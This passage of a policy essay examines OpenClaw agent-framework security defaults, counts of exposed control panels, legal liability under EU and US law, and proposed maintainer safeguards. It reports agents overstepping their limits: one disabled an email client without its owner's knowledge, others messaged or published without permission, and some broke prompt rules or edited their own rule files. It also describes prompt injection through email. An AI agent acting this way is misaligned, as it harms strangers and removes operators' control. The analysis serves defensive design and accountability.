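Default passwords are the least well measured of these cases. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about sixty factory logins. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) put its peak at roughly 600,000 devices. Since April 2024 the United Kingdom has banned the sale of new consumer devices with a shared factory password. Devices sold earlier keep their shared passwords, and botnets infect devices worldwide, so a global count of infections would reveal little about the effect of one country's rule. By November 2016, a variant of Mirai was also spreading through a flaw in home routers that required no password.

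### Where OpenClaw's gateway listens

OpenClaw had tens of thousands of exposed installations even though its basic network default was already safe when it became popular. Its central process, the gateway, provides a control panel that the operator opens in a browser through port 18789. A stranger who gets into the panel can tell the agent what to do, which by default includes running commands. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the gateway listens only on the local machine unless the operator changes this, and the project recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. Yet Censys, an internet-scanning company, found 21,639 publicly reachable installations on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week before.

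*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a third-party check of the code of OpenClaw version 2026.2.6-3, found that the software opened its control panel to every network by default only when installed with Docker, a tool that runs programs in isolated containers. One explanation, that the default was unsafe, therefore applied only to those installations. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) had reported a finding by the security rating firm SecurityScorecard that OpenClaw opens the panel to every network "out of the box".

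According to later documentation, the ordinary installation still listened only on the local machine in September, and OpenClaw refuses to start the gateway on any other address without a password, token or similar check. With Docker, the default in February was "lan", meaning every address. The manual setup steps for version 2026.5.7 in May and the setup script in September used the same default.

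The exception exists because a container has its own private network, so a gateway that accepts only local connections would be unreachable even from the operator's own browser, according to OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage*. Whether the panel is visible from the internet depends on how Docker passes the port through and on the firewall. A home router normally blocks incoming connections, but a rented server has a public address and may have nothing to block them.

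For operators who did open the port, the default on passwords mattered more. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) traces that default through the project's changelog. A gateway with no password or token configured used to let everyone in. It also trusted any connection that seemed to come from the same machine. Many operators put a reverse proxy in front of the gateway, a program that receives connections from the internet and forwards them, and this made every connection seem local. OpenClaw fixed both problems on 26 January 2026.

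The fix did not help people who had not updated. In SecurityScorecard's February data, 78% of exposed control panels still carried one of the project's earlier names, 39.5% Clawdbot and 38.5% Moltbot. Some of these installations were less than two weeks old, because the name OpenClaw was only ten days old when the report appeared, so the earlier names are weaker evidence of dangerously outdated software than the third-party check suggests. The Clawdbot installations are more worrying, since the project dropped that name the day after the fix.

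### How hosts and tutorials undid the default

In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, João Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, retraces the steps of an operator who wants to reach an agent from anywhere and has rented a cheap server. During setup, the operator can choose to have the gateway listen on the local machine, on every address, or on a private network called Tailscale. The operator doesn't use Tailscale and picks every address.

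The browser then cannot connect properly because the page is not encrypted. The error message lists two recommended fixes, both safe, and then the setting that turns the check off. The operator turns the check off and gets another error, this time for a missing token. Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as the token.

This operator got past OpenClaw's safe default, a warning and two error messages in a few minutes, without meaning any harm. The local-only default works well for someone sitting at the machine where the agent runs. On a rented server, it blocks everyone from the control panel, including the owner, so people who don't know how to set up a tunnel have a strong reason to remove it. About 70% of the installations in SecurityScorecard's data were on two cloud hosts, Alibaba Cloud and DigitalOcean.

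Some hosts and sellers removed the protection in advance or explained how to do it:

- Tencent Cloud's *OpenClaw Install* tells people who reinstall an existing server to open port 18789 in the firewall, and calls this "critical for OpenClaw's runtime". An operator with a tunnel doesn't need to.
- A seller called NetBridgeData offers a ready-made server image on Alibaba Cloud's marketplace. Its listing gives the panel's address as the server's public address, without encryption, and uses the server's hostname as the token. The example is a long string that would be hard to guess, but a hostname is not meant to be secret.
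- E2B, which rents out temporary cloud machines, publishes a recipe that opens the gateway to every address and turns off the approval of new devices. If the operator supplies no token, the recipe uses "my-gateway-token", which is printed on the page. The machine shuts down after an hour unless the operator extends it, and the page explains how to turn device approval back on.

A host can also keep the default. Huawei Cloud (2026) leaves port 18789 closed on its OpenClaw servers until the customer opens it.

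Tencent recommends running the agent on a rented server, partly to keep it away from personal files. This is sound advice, but it also puts the control panel on a machine with a public address. On 10 March, China's cyber emergency team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" and noted that the country's big cloud platforms all offered one-click deployment (World Internet Conference, 2026). Customers of these services start with the host's default settings, which may differ from the maintainers'. A survey of how many operators keep the default settings would therefore have to record how each one installed OpenClaw.

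No scan shows how many of the exposed installations came from Docker, proxies, templates or operators who chose "every address" themselves. From outside, a control panel looks much the same whatever exposed it. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies autonomous agents, attributes the exposure to Docker mistakes, cloud deployment and deliberate choice, but gives no breakdown. Bugs also contributed. GitLab's *GHSA-qw99-grcx-4pvm* (2026) describes a helper for OpenClaw's Chrome extension that treated the code for "every address" as a local address and could therefore be exposed to the network.

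### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw installations range from hundreds to about half a million. MITRE (2026) describes a researcher who had found hundreds by 25 January. Two months later, an executive at the security company Cato Networks looked up the figure on Censys during an interview and got almost 500,000, according to Claw Times. Within days, CyberDesserts ran a narrower Censys search and got 63,070 (*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, 2026). The latest figure is from Censys itself, which told Axios that it had found more than 54,000 control panels as of July (Sabin, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, 2026).

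| When (2026) | Who searched | Figure | What the search counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000 | Distinct installations seen on any day, port 18789 only |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Installations, on 28,663 addresses |
| Later in February | SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 | Running total on its dashboard |
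| Late March | Cato Networks | Almost 500,000 | Unpublished search on Censys |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Censys's OpenClaw label, four ports |
| July | Censys | Over 54,000 | Control panels |

These figures overlap heavily and must not be added together. The same server could appear in every row.

The counts differ partly because the searches defined an installation differently. SecurityScorecard found 1.4 installations per address, based on the two totals reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Bitsight added up thirteen days of scans, so its count included servers that people had rented for an afternoon and then deleted. The January search by Censys looked for the project's two older names, so it would have missed any panel with the new name, which was then a day old.

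Some of the growth probably came from the scan finding deployments that already existed. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* attributes its rising total to new users. There were many, but the search found the first 40,000 deployments in its first 24 hours and was still running. New installations alone can't easily explain the rise to more than 135,000 the same month.

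There is also no good evidence that exposure fell. CyberDesserts reports a drop of about 53% between February and the end of March, but it calculated this by comparing figures from two different companies, SecurityScorecard and Censys. The drop of about 14%, from 63,070 in March to around 54,000 in July, is based on one company's data, but it could reflect a different search, fewer users or better settings.

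Decoys inflate the totals by an unknown amount. Fogel and Cohen set up a fake gateway to attract attackers, and the first probes reached it within minutes. Security companies commonly set up such decoys, and the scanners that produce these counts would also pick up a convincing one.

A reachable installation is not necessarily unprotected, though assuming so is the most common mistake. Censys noted in January that most of the installations it found asked for a token. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who reported the proxy problem to the project, found more than 1,800 control panels in an early search. According to HackingPassion, eight were completely open, 47 had working authentication, and the rest were "somewhere in between", which leaves nearly all of them unclassified. An installation with a login page can still be vulnerable if its token is one letter long or the software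 has a known flaw.

Estimates of how many had such a flaw vary just as much. SiliconANGLE gives SecurityScorecard's figure as 63% of installations, but the company's own article gives 35.4%. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 installations as open to remote takeover, which is 32% of the 40,214 it counted. The safest conclusion is that tens of thousands of OpenClaw control panels were reachable from the internet between the end of January and July 2026. Most of them probably asked for some kind of login, and the number of agents strangers could command is unknown. Nobody measured the share of open gateways just before and just after the fix of 26 January, which would have been the best test of that default.

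### A closed port and a written rule

OpenClaw's gateway won't start without a token, and no language model is involved in that check. In the retention model given earlier, an installation that keeps the local-only default has almost no chance of being reachable from outside, barring bugs and proxies, so exposure depends almost entirely on how many operators, hosts and tutorials change the setting. The effect of a line in AGENTS.md or SOUL.md depends both on whether the operator keeps it and on whether the agent follows it. Even if the operator keeps every word, the agent may ignore the line, as agents on Moltbook did when they had both a rule to ask before posting in public and a checklist that included commenting.

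A study of reported OpenClaw failures, *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), gives a rough idea of how much of the trouble is of the first kind. It sorted the reports by the standard categories of software weakness. Access control failures made up 35.3% of the weaknesses, exposure 18.4%, and injection, which includes hidden instructions in text the agent reads, 16.7%. These are shares of what people noticed and reported, so they don't show how often each problem occurs.

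More than half of the weaknesses therefore fall into categories where code can do a lot, but not all of them are as simple to fix as an open port. The access category includes agents that went beyond what their operators had intended. One person had connected an agent to Discord and Telegram, and complained that it started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Code could have kept that agent off Instagram by withholding the login. But the agent was supposed to write on Discord, so code would have had to distinguish wanted messages from unwanted ones there.

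Attackers are also likely to adapt, as they did with macros. Fogel and Cohen's decoy recorded some visitors who tried to talk the agent into misbehaving and others who sent commands directly to the gateway. Closing the port blocks both groups, but it doesn't protect against instructions hidden in an email, because the agent fetches the email itself.

It is also much harder to find out whether a written rule works. Bitsight could scan the entire internet for open gateways in a few hours and repeat this every day. But a scan can't count the agents that post without asking, because their workspace files and transcripts are private.

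## Who is answerable for a hobbyist's agent

In Shapira and colleagues' trial, a researcher asked someone else's agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its whole email client without its owner's knowledge. Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for blame without deciding among them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the framework's developers and the model provider.

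The agent is the easiest candidate to rule out, because it has no legal duties and no money to pay damages. When an agent posts publicly, the platform it posts on is another candidate.

### Foreseeability, control and cost

Negligence law offers three ways to compare the remaining parties: whether they could have expected this kind of harm, whether they could have prevented it, and what prevention would have cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the last of these as a formula. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

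B < P × L

Suppose one agent in 10,000 each year publishes something that costs a stranger $50,000, and a check on public posts would prevent half of these cases. (All figures in this example are invented.) The check would then save an average of 0.5 × 1/10,000 × $50,000 = $2.50 per agent per year. An operator who built it alone might need 20 hours, or $600 at $30 an hour, so omitting the check would not be careless.

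A maintainer whose software runs 100,000 agents would prevent $250,000 of harm a year with the same check. If the check cost $50,000 to build and each operator spent two minutes a year answering its prompts, the total cost, including the operators' time, would be $150,000. By Hand's formula, the maintainer would be careless to leave the check out.

Nobody knows the real value of P, but a maintainer has to build a check only once for everyone. Reviewing drafts, however, is easier for the operator, who can read one in seconds before it goes out and knows who the agent is writing about. A maintainer would have to hire people to read strangers' mail.

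### The case against each party

The operator started the agent, gave it accounts, benefits from its work and can switch it off. Employers answer for what their employees do at work, even when the employers have done nothing wrong, partly because they benefit from that work. The same reasoning could apply to operators, but the comparison is imperfect. Shapira and colleagues cite the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who notes that an AI agent has wide discretion and may know things the person it acts for does not, but the mechanisms that keep human agents loyal are missing.

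Operators also differ in what they could have foreseen. An operator who tells an agent to answer strangers without asking first, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, should expect it to offend somebody. The parent who installed OpenClaw to watch for school emails, and read that the defaults required no action, has a much better excuse.

That excuse is also the best argument for holding the maintainer responsible. A maintainer who tells beginners they can leave the settings alone has in effect made the choice for them. The maintainer also sees risks that no single operator can. In its announcement of the foundation, OpenClaw put the number of new agents at 4.5 million a week. It didn't explain the count, which may include many short-lived or duplicate agents. If the count is roughly right, a problem that affects one new agent in a million will occur four or five times among each week's new agents.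 China's cyber emergency team publicly criticised the default settings in March 2026, so the maintainer can hardly call problems with them unforeseeable.

Operators can accept risks to their own files but not on behalf of strangers, so the maintainers' defence that the permissive defaults suit a single trusted operator doesn't cover risks to anyone else. A better objection to holding maintainers answerable is that people who give software away might stop if they had to pay for its misuse. That is a serious concern for a volunteer with a weekend project, which OpenClaw was in November 2025, but it is much less persuasive for a foundation with full-time staff and corporate donors.

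**The model provider** supplies the model that writes the insult or the harmful command, and could train it to refuse. Prompt injection tests commissioned by Anthropic showed that models vary a lot in how easily they can be manipulated. The provider also earns money from usage, whatever the agent is doing. Shapira and colleagues mention unjust enrichment, a legal doctrine that lets a court make a company give up profits it gained unfairly at someone else's expense. The doctrine would affect a provider that charges for each token more than a foundation with no sales.

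The provider often lacks context, though. A request to publish a critical post about a named person could come from a journalist. A provider may also see only part of an agent's work if the operator switches between providers, as MJ Rathbun's did, and none of it if the operator runs an open-weight model at home.

How far **the platform** is answerable depends largely on whether it invited the agent. Moltbook did, and its checklist gave it more control over agents' visits than OpenClaw's maintainers had. GitHub did not invite MJ Rathbun, and matplotlib's rules required a person to be involved. A platform like GitHub can easily remove a post once someone reports it, but checking everything in advance would take a lot of work.

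These arguments mostly concern different precautions, so accepting one does not rule out the others. The operator is best placed to supervise a particular agent, the maintainer to decide what the agent does when nobody supervises it, the provider to make the model refuse plainly harmful requests, and the platform to remove what gets through. An operator who switches off a safe default takes on much of the maintainer's share of the responsibility.

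### The EU's secure-by-default rule

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest to regulating defaults directly. It requires products within its scope to have "a secure by default configuration", based on a risk assessment, and to let users restore the original state. It makes an exception for products tailor-made for a business customer.

The Act does not list secure settings. On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on how manufacturers should assess risk. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers must aim for the level of security the law requires, whatever their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. A manufacturer therefore could not justify a default of running commands without approval just by calling it "intentional UX". It would have to show that the default was safe enough for foreseeable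 uses, which for a personal agent include reading email from strangers.

However, the Act is about cybersecurity. EU law defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. If hidden instructions in an email made an agent leak its operator's files, that would qualify. An agent using its own account to insult someone probably would not, so even full compliance might not have helped Scott Shambaugh.

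The Act's requirements depend on a party's role:

| Role | Who has it | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act | An individual who publishes free software without monetising it, or anyone who only contributes code to another's project | None | None |
| Open-source steward | An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use | Written security policy, cooperation with authorities, some reporting | None |
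| Manufacturer | Whoever develops a product and markets it under their own name in the course of a commercial activity | Secure defaults, security updates (usually for at least five years), reporting | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of one and more detail within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide. The Commission's guidance is not binding and changed none of these dates. A wider package of digital laws with cybersecurity provisions was still being negotiated in June, when the Council of the European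 Union (2026) discussed a fourth compromise text.

A product that reached the market before December 2027 must meet the main requirements only if its manufacturer substantially modifies it after that date. For software, this depends on whether an update changes the product's purpose or security risks. An agent framework with several releases a week could soon make such a change.

### Volunteers, stewards or manufacturers?

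The OpenClaw Foundation is a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt American nonprofit. Its largest donor is the University of Michigan. OpenAI is also a major donor and supplies computing for running models. The investor Dave Morin was the first outside member of the board. The foundation had ten full-time staff, including six engineers, when it announced the team. Tencent and Red Hat also provide maintainers.

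Peter Steinberger still has the most influence over the software. According to the announcement, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". He works at OpenAI, where, according to the same announcement, he leads Claw Labs, a team that works on improvements shared with OpenClaw. OpenAI has committed to keeping the project independent, but an employee of one model provider still has the main say over defaults that affect every provider's customers.

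The foundation is probably not a manufacturer. According to its project overview, OpenClaw runs on donations and "sells nothing: no paid tier, no hosted service, no token". An ordinary installation sends it only a version check, so users do not hand over personal data in exchange for the software. Under the Act, a nonprofit's development of open-source software is not a commercial activity if the nonprofit puts all its earnings after costs toward nonprofit aims. According to Orrick, donations count as commercial only when they amount to a price for the software. A paid tier would change this, but the foundation could still be a steward for a separate free version.

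The foundation fits the Act's definition of a steward quite closely, and is not a volunteer in the legal sense either. A steward is an organisation that systematically supports particular open-source software intended for commercial activities and ensures that it remains viable. The Act treats software as intended for commercial use when, for example, companies that build it into paid products regularly contribute code or money. Microsoft based its Scout agents on OpenClaw's technology and contributes code to the project.

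Individual contributors have no duties under the Act for a project they do not control. Steinberger cannot personally be a steward, because a steward must be a legal person, such as a company or foundation. It is less clear whether OpenAI, Tencent and Red Hat are stewards. The Commission declined to clarify that organisations providing only incidental support are not stewards, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. These companies provide more than incidental support, but a steward must also play a main role in keeping the project going, and the foundation was set up to do that.

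If the foundation is a steward, the secure-by-default requirement does not apply to it, but it needs a documented policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. It already has much of this, including an incident response plan and 647 published security advisories as of 27 August 2026. Authorities can ask to see the policy but cannot fine a steward for breaking the Act.

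A steward involved in development also has to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. Article 24 extends this duty to stewards but is not among the provisions that take effect early, so on a literal reading their duty begins in December 2027, more than a year after manufacturers' does.

The foundation and the authorities could disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. In the May 2026 version of its security page, OpenClaw lists prompt injection among the reports it usually closes without action, unless the attack also gets past a login, policy, sandbox or similar boundary. The Act's broader definition covers any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. An attacker who used hidden instructions to take over agents running on the default settings would arguably be exploiting such a weakness, even if OpenClaw was working as designed.

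**Companies that build products on OpenClaw** could be manufacturers under the Act. Manufacturers must check the open-source components they use and make sure the whole product complies. This gives these companies a legal reason to press the foundation for safer defaults, or to change the defaults themselves. NVIDIA distributes NemoClaw and makes money from the chips that run such software, which may be enough to make the distribution commercial. A host that runs OpenClaw on its own servers may be outside the Act, because software that people use remotely usually is. A seller who charges for a ready-made image with an open control panel is harder to classify.

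The rule on secure defaults will therefore apply to some of the businesses that adapt OpenClaw, but probably not to the free version that most hobbyists install.

### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

The EU's AI Act also exempts some open-source systems. The 2024 text, as quoted by the think tank OpenForum Europe, excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 bans certain practices. Article 50 requires providers, among other things, to design systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited" because of these exceptions.

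Article 50 seems meant for systems like an agent that emails strangers, and OpenClaw's default operating rules do not tell the agent to disclose what it is. But it is hard to say who would be breaking the law. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of a user, so a hobbyist usually has none. The foundation publishes a framework without a model and could argue that it is not the provider of a finished AI system. The model provider does not control who the agent contacts.

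Even the scope of the exemption is uncertain, because "free and open-source AI system" has no settled meaning, according to a summary by EOLE, a conference on open-source law. The summary also lists separate exceptions for providers of open general-purpose models, so the Act may impose fewer obligations on developers of open models than on developers of closed ones.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The high-risk category covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, so an agent that watches for school emails is unlikely to be in it.

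### Who pays for the damage

Unlike these two acts, the EU's new Product Liability Directive is designed to compensate people harmed by an agent. It applies through each member state's national laws to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product even when people use it online. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

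The Directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably protects the foundation. A company that builds the same code into a commercial product can be liable for a defect in it. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, which could include a deleted family photo archive. It does not cover damage to reputation, so the victim of a hostile post would have to rely on national defamation or privacy law. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

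Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This wording could cover an operator, a maintainer and a model provider. The law does not create a new right to sue, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that others share the blame.

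The operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun therefore could not win in California just by showing that the agent wrote the post alone. The operator could argue that nobody would have expected a coding agent to attack a volunteer. That argument was fairly strong in February 2026, but the publicity about this case has weakened it for anyone who gives an agent similar instructions now.

Courts may also look to technical standards when they decide what a careful operator or developer should have done. Shapira and colleagues note that NIST, America's standards agency, announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorisation and security as priorities. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, but a developer who ignored a widely used one would need to explain why.

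### What a no-warranty licence covers

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, which provides software "as is", without warranty, and disclaims the authors' liability for claims "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". An operator who loses an inbox because of a permissive default would probably struggle to recover damages from the maintainers.

The licence's disclaimer of liability has limits, even between the framework's developer and the hobbyist. Many legal systems do not let people exclude liability for harm they cause deliberately, and some do not let businesses exclude it for injuries caused by negligence. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude liability under the Product Liability Directive, or a disclaimer to avoid regulatory duties.

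A stranger who receives a harmful email from an agent has never accepted the licence, so its disclaimer does not remove their claims against the maintainers. To succeed, the stranger would still have to persuade a court that the maintainers owed a duty of care to people who never used their software, and courts are often reluctant to recognise one when the loss is purely financial. If the operator had changed the default, the maintainers could also argue that their own choice did not cause the harm.

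### Where an injured stranger stands

The operator is usually the most promising defendant for someone an agent has defamed. In the United States, a private individual generally has to prove that the publisher of a false statement was at least negligent, and a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Both standards are hard to apply to an operator who never read the post. A court would have to decide whether letting an agent publish about real people unsupervised is negligent, or even reckless. The operator's instructions and any safeguards the operator had switched off would be important evidence.

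A claim against the platform is difficult in the United States, where section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what others post. Section 230 would probably protect GitHub in a case like Shambaugh's. Moltbook's checklist is different because Moltbook wrote it. It is contested whether section 230 protects a model provider from liability for text its model composed. In the EU, a host can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly, so reporting the post to the host is a sensible first step.

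The biggest obstacle may be finding the operator. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward voluntarily but never gave a name. A victim can ask a court to order a platform or internet provider to identify an account holder, but this takes time and money and may lead only to a throwaway email address. Even a hobbyist who is identified may not be able to pay a large award. Shapira and colleagues cite proposals to give every agent an identifier that leads back to a responsible person. That would help victims more than most changes to liability law, though courts would need access to the identifier without every hobbyist's name being made public.

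## What framework maintainers should take responsibility for

Maintainers should be responsible for what an unmodified installation foreseeably does, and operators for what they change or request. This is because a maintainer can fix a default once for everyone, while only the operator knows what a particular agent is for. This proposal would probably require more of OpenClaw's maintainers than European law does.

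"Unmodified" has to mean unmodified by the operator. If an agent rewrites its own SOUL.md because the default text says it can, the maintainers should be responsible for the result. They should also be responsible for recipes they publish, such as the Molty prompt. A host that changes the settings before selling an installation takes over responsibility for them. In the MJ Rathbun case, the operator would be responsible for telling the agent to respond to people without asking, and the maintainers would be responsible for shipping software that let an agent publish an attack on a named person without anyone seeing it first.

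Parts of this proposal already exist elsewhere. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) recommends approval enforced by software, more autonomy for low-risk tasks than for high-stakes ones, logging, and testing before use. But its advice is for people who deploy OpenClaw. A company with a security team can follow it, while most hobbyists will never see it unless the maintainers build it into the defaults. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) comes closer to describing a maintainer's duty, since it traces risk both to the model and to how a framework allocates authority and isolates execution.

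### Approval for public and irreversible actions

By default, OpenClaw should hold four kinds of action until the operator approves them: publishing something strangers can read, writing to somebody for the first time, spending money, and deleting something permanently. The approval prompt would show the final text and any recipients, the amount to be spent, or the files to be deleted. If nobody answers, the action would not happen. Searching an inbox or replying to the operator would need no approval.

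An agent with a shell can publish without using the messaging tool, so the check on publishing belongs where the password is kept. OpenClaw already has an optional system that gives the agent a placeholder instead of a password and inserts the real one only for connections to approved sites. The maintainers could extend it to hold any request to publish. An agent that bypassed the system would have no password to log in with. The hard part would be writing rules for each popular site that distinguish publishing from reading. A browser that is already logged in would need a similar check.

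*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this kind of approval. It rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents as simulations and ran five models through them. When a simulated user had to confirm risky actions, none of 135 sessions ended in harm. That user approved only what the task called for, so real people, who approve nearly everything when prompts are frequent, would do worse. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, also finished a smaller share of its tasks with confirmation (7 of 27, or 26%) than without any defence (94 of 234, or 40%). Both results favour saving prompts for a few serious actions.

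Apache Magpie's *Principles of agentic interaction for open-source maintainers* requires a person to approve every change individually, and does not accept standing permissions or "yes to all". That is reasonable for an agent's post about a stranger, but too strict for emails to a child's teacher, where the parent should be able to approve the address once.

### Rules the agent cannot rewrite

Safety rules should not be in the default SOUL.md, because its text invites the agent to edit the file. OpenClaw's personality guide advises against turning SOUL.md into "a security policy dump", which is good advice if the rules can be kept elsewhere. AGENTS.md is only slightly better, because the agent can edit that too. The "Safety defaults" section of OpenClaw's optional operating rules is ordinary text in a file that operators copy by hand.

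The base prompt is a better place for a few short rules about private information, destructive commands and unrequested public posts, because it ships with the program and each update replaces it. An operator could still turn a rule off in the configuration file, but wouldn't lose it by pasting in a new personality.

Agents can break a rule even when it is in their prompt. In one simulation by Wang and colleagues, the prompt forbade agents to message other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents that could not finish their task without help posted on a shared message board.

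Warning a model just before it acts may work better than giving it a general rule. The same researchers took scenarios in which a model had usually caused harm and added a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 2.5% of sessions (1 of 40) with this note, compared with 58% when the note named only the hazard. The other four models improved less, with harm rates of up to 62%. Whenever an agent is about to publish, OpenClaw could add a note that, for example, anyone can read the post and deleting it may not remove every copy. This would take little work, but it could not replace approval.

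### Limited initiative at first

Maintainers can keep the scheduled check that wakes the agent, but scheduled turns should start with permission only to read and to report to the operator. OpenClaw can already enforce most of this. In a read-only session, the model never receives the tools for editing files, and the software refuses shell commands. Some agents read email through shell commands, so maintainers would also have to supply a separate tool for reading email.

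Operators could then extend the agent's freedom one task at a time. For example, if the school writes at ten in the evening about a missing form, the agent would send the parent a draft reply with two buttons, one to send it and one to let the agent answer the school during scheduled turns in future. In March, OpenClaw's tighter tool profile annoyed people partly because the agent refused requests without offering a way to approve them.

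### A label and a contact

Anything an agent publishes should be labeled as written by an AI agent and include a way to reach the operator. The contact could be a forwarding address, so hobbyists would not have to publish their names. OpenClaw would prompt the operator for this contact when they first let the agent publish, and send a test message to check that it works.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists twenty conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for an AI system, and finds seventeen of them in OpenClaw and the MJ Rathbun case. For days, the agent was the only party anyone could identify. The paper attributes the agent's human-seeming identity to OpenClaw's default configuration. That goes too far, because the template supplies no human name, GitHub account or blog, although it also did not tell the agent to disclose that it was an AI. If Shambaugh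 had had a working contact for the operator, he could have asked them to take the post down on the first day, although they could have ignored the request.

The projects that receive agents' contributions can't easily solve this themselves. According to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), only two of six open-source projects, LLVM and matplotlib, had policies that covered agents acting on their own. The other four held "the contributor" responsible, which doesn't help much when nobody can find a person behind the agent.

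OpenClaw has a feature that labels could build on. When several people share an agent, OpenClaw can credit them as co-authors of the code the agent writes. The software enforces this credit in commits and pull requests it creates itself, but when the agent commits through ordinary Git commands, the credit depends on the agent following its prompt. Labels would have the same gap unless the publishing check also refused unlabelled posts.

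### A reason for every change

When maintainers change default text, they should record the old and new wording, the reason for the change and the behaviour it might affect. Steinberger's note of December 2025 did much of this by describing what changed in each template and why. The September 2026 release notes did not mention the looser rule on public posts. The maintainers might have noticed the change if they had needed to give a reason for it.

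Operators need a similar record of their own files. If Git is installed, OpenClaw sets up each new workspace as a Git repository, which can store every version of a file. But it leaves the operator's instructions to determine when to save. OpenClaw should save SOUL.md and AGENTS.md after every change and record whether the operator or the agent made the change. MJ Rathbun's operator could not say which model had introduced or modified the most combative lines in SOUL.md, which an automatic record would have shown.

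### Correcting text that people already have

OpenClaw does not overwrite workspace files, so a corrected template reaches only new workspaces. Nous Research's Hermes Agent has the same problem with its own SOUL.md. Files that people copy by hand, following OpenClaw's documentation, don't receive later corrections either.

To offer a correction safely, OpenClaw would have to compare the template the workspace started with, the operator's current file and the corrected template.

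- If the file still matches the old template, OpenClaw installs the correction, keeps the old file and tells the operator how to undo the change.
- If the operator has edited other lines, OpenClaw changes only the corrected sentence and shows the difference.
- If the sentence itself has changed, OpenClaw shows both versions and lets the operator choose.

In the first case, maintainers make the change instead of offering it, because people who never open the file would probably ignore an offer too. Maintainers should therefore do this only for safety corrections, not for changes to an agent's personality, such as its sense of humour.

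OpenClaw's repair tool, Doctor, has already done something similar with heartbeat checklists. It converted them into scheduled jobs, archived the originals and kept people's later edits. If a checklist conflicted with the agent's existing notes, Doctor kept both and printed a notice.

Hermes could avoid most of this work because, according to Nous Research's *Use SOUL with Hermes*, it uses a built-in identity when SOUL.md is missing or empty. An update can replace the built-in text without changing anyone's file. But Hermes also creates a SOUL.md file for new users, which weakens this advantage. A framework could instead create the file only when an operator wants to change something, so that everyone else would always have the current default.

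### Incident reports

OpenClaw has a good process for security flaws. After fixing one, the maintainers consider writing an automatic check for similar code, and they had 148 such checks when they described the process. It doesn't cover harmful behaviour that isn't a security flaw, such as an agent insulting a stranger. The maintainers should accept reports of such behaviour from anyone, including people who have never installed OpenClaw, and publish the confirmed ones with private details removed. They could then use each one as a scenario for testing later templates.

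A useful incident report includes the model version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the tool output just before the harm, but Wang and colleagues found that public reports seldom do. In 51 of their incident simulations, none of the five main models caused harm, and 11 of those simulations needed a product detail that the report had left out. OpenClaw could supply a command that collects this information and any differences between the workspace files and the templates, so that the operator can check them before sending the report. Its audit log would not be enough, because it never stores prompts or message text and deletes entries after 30 days.

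### Testing a template before it ships

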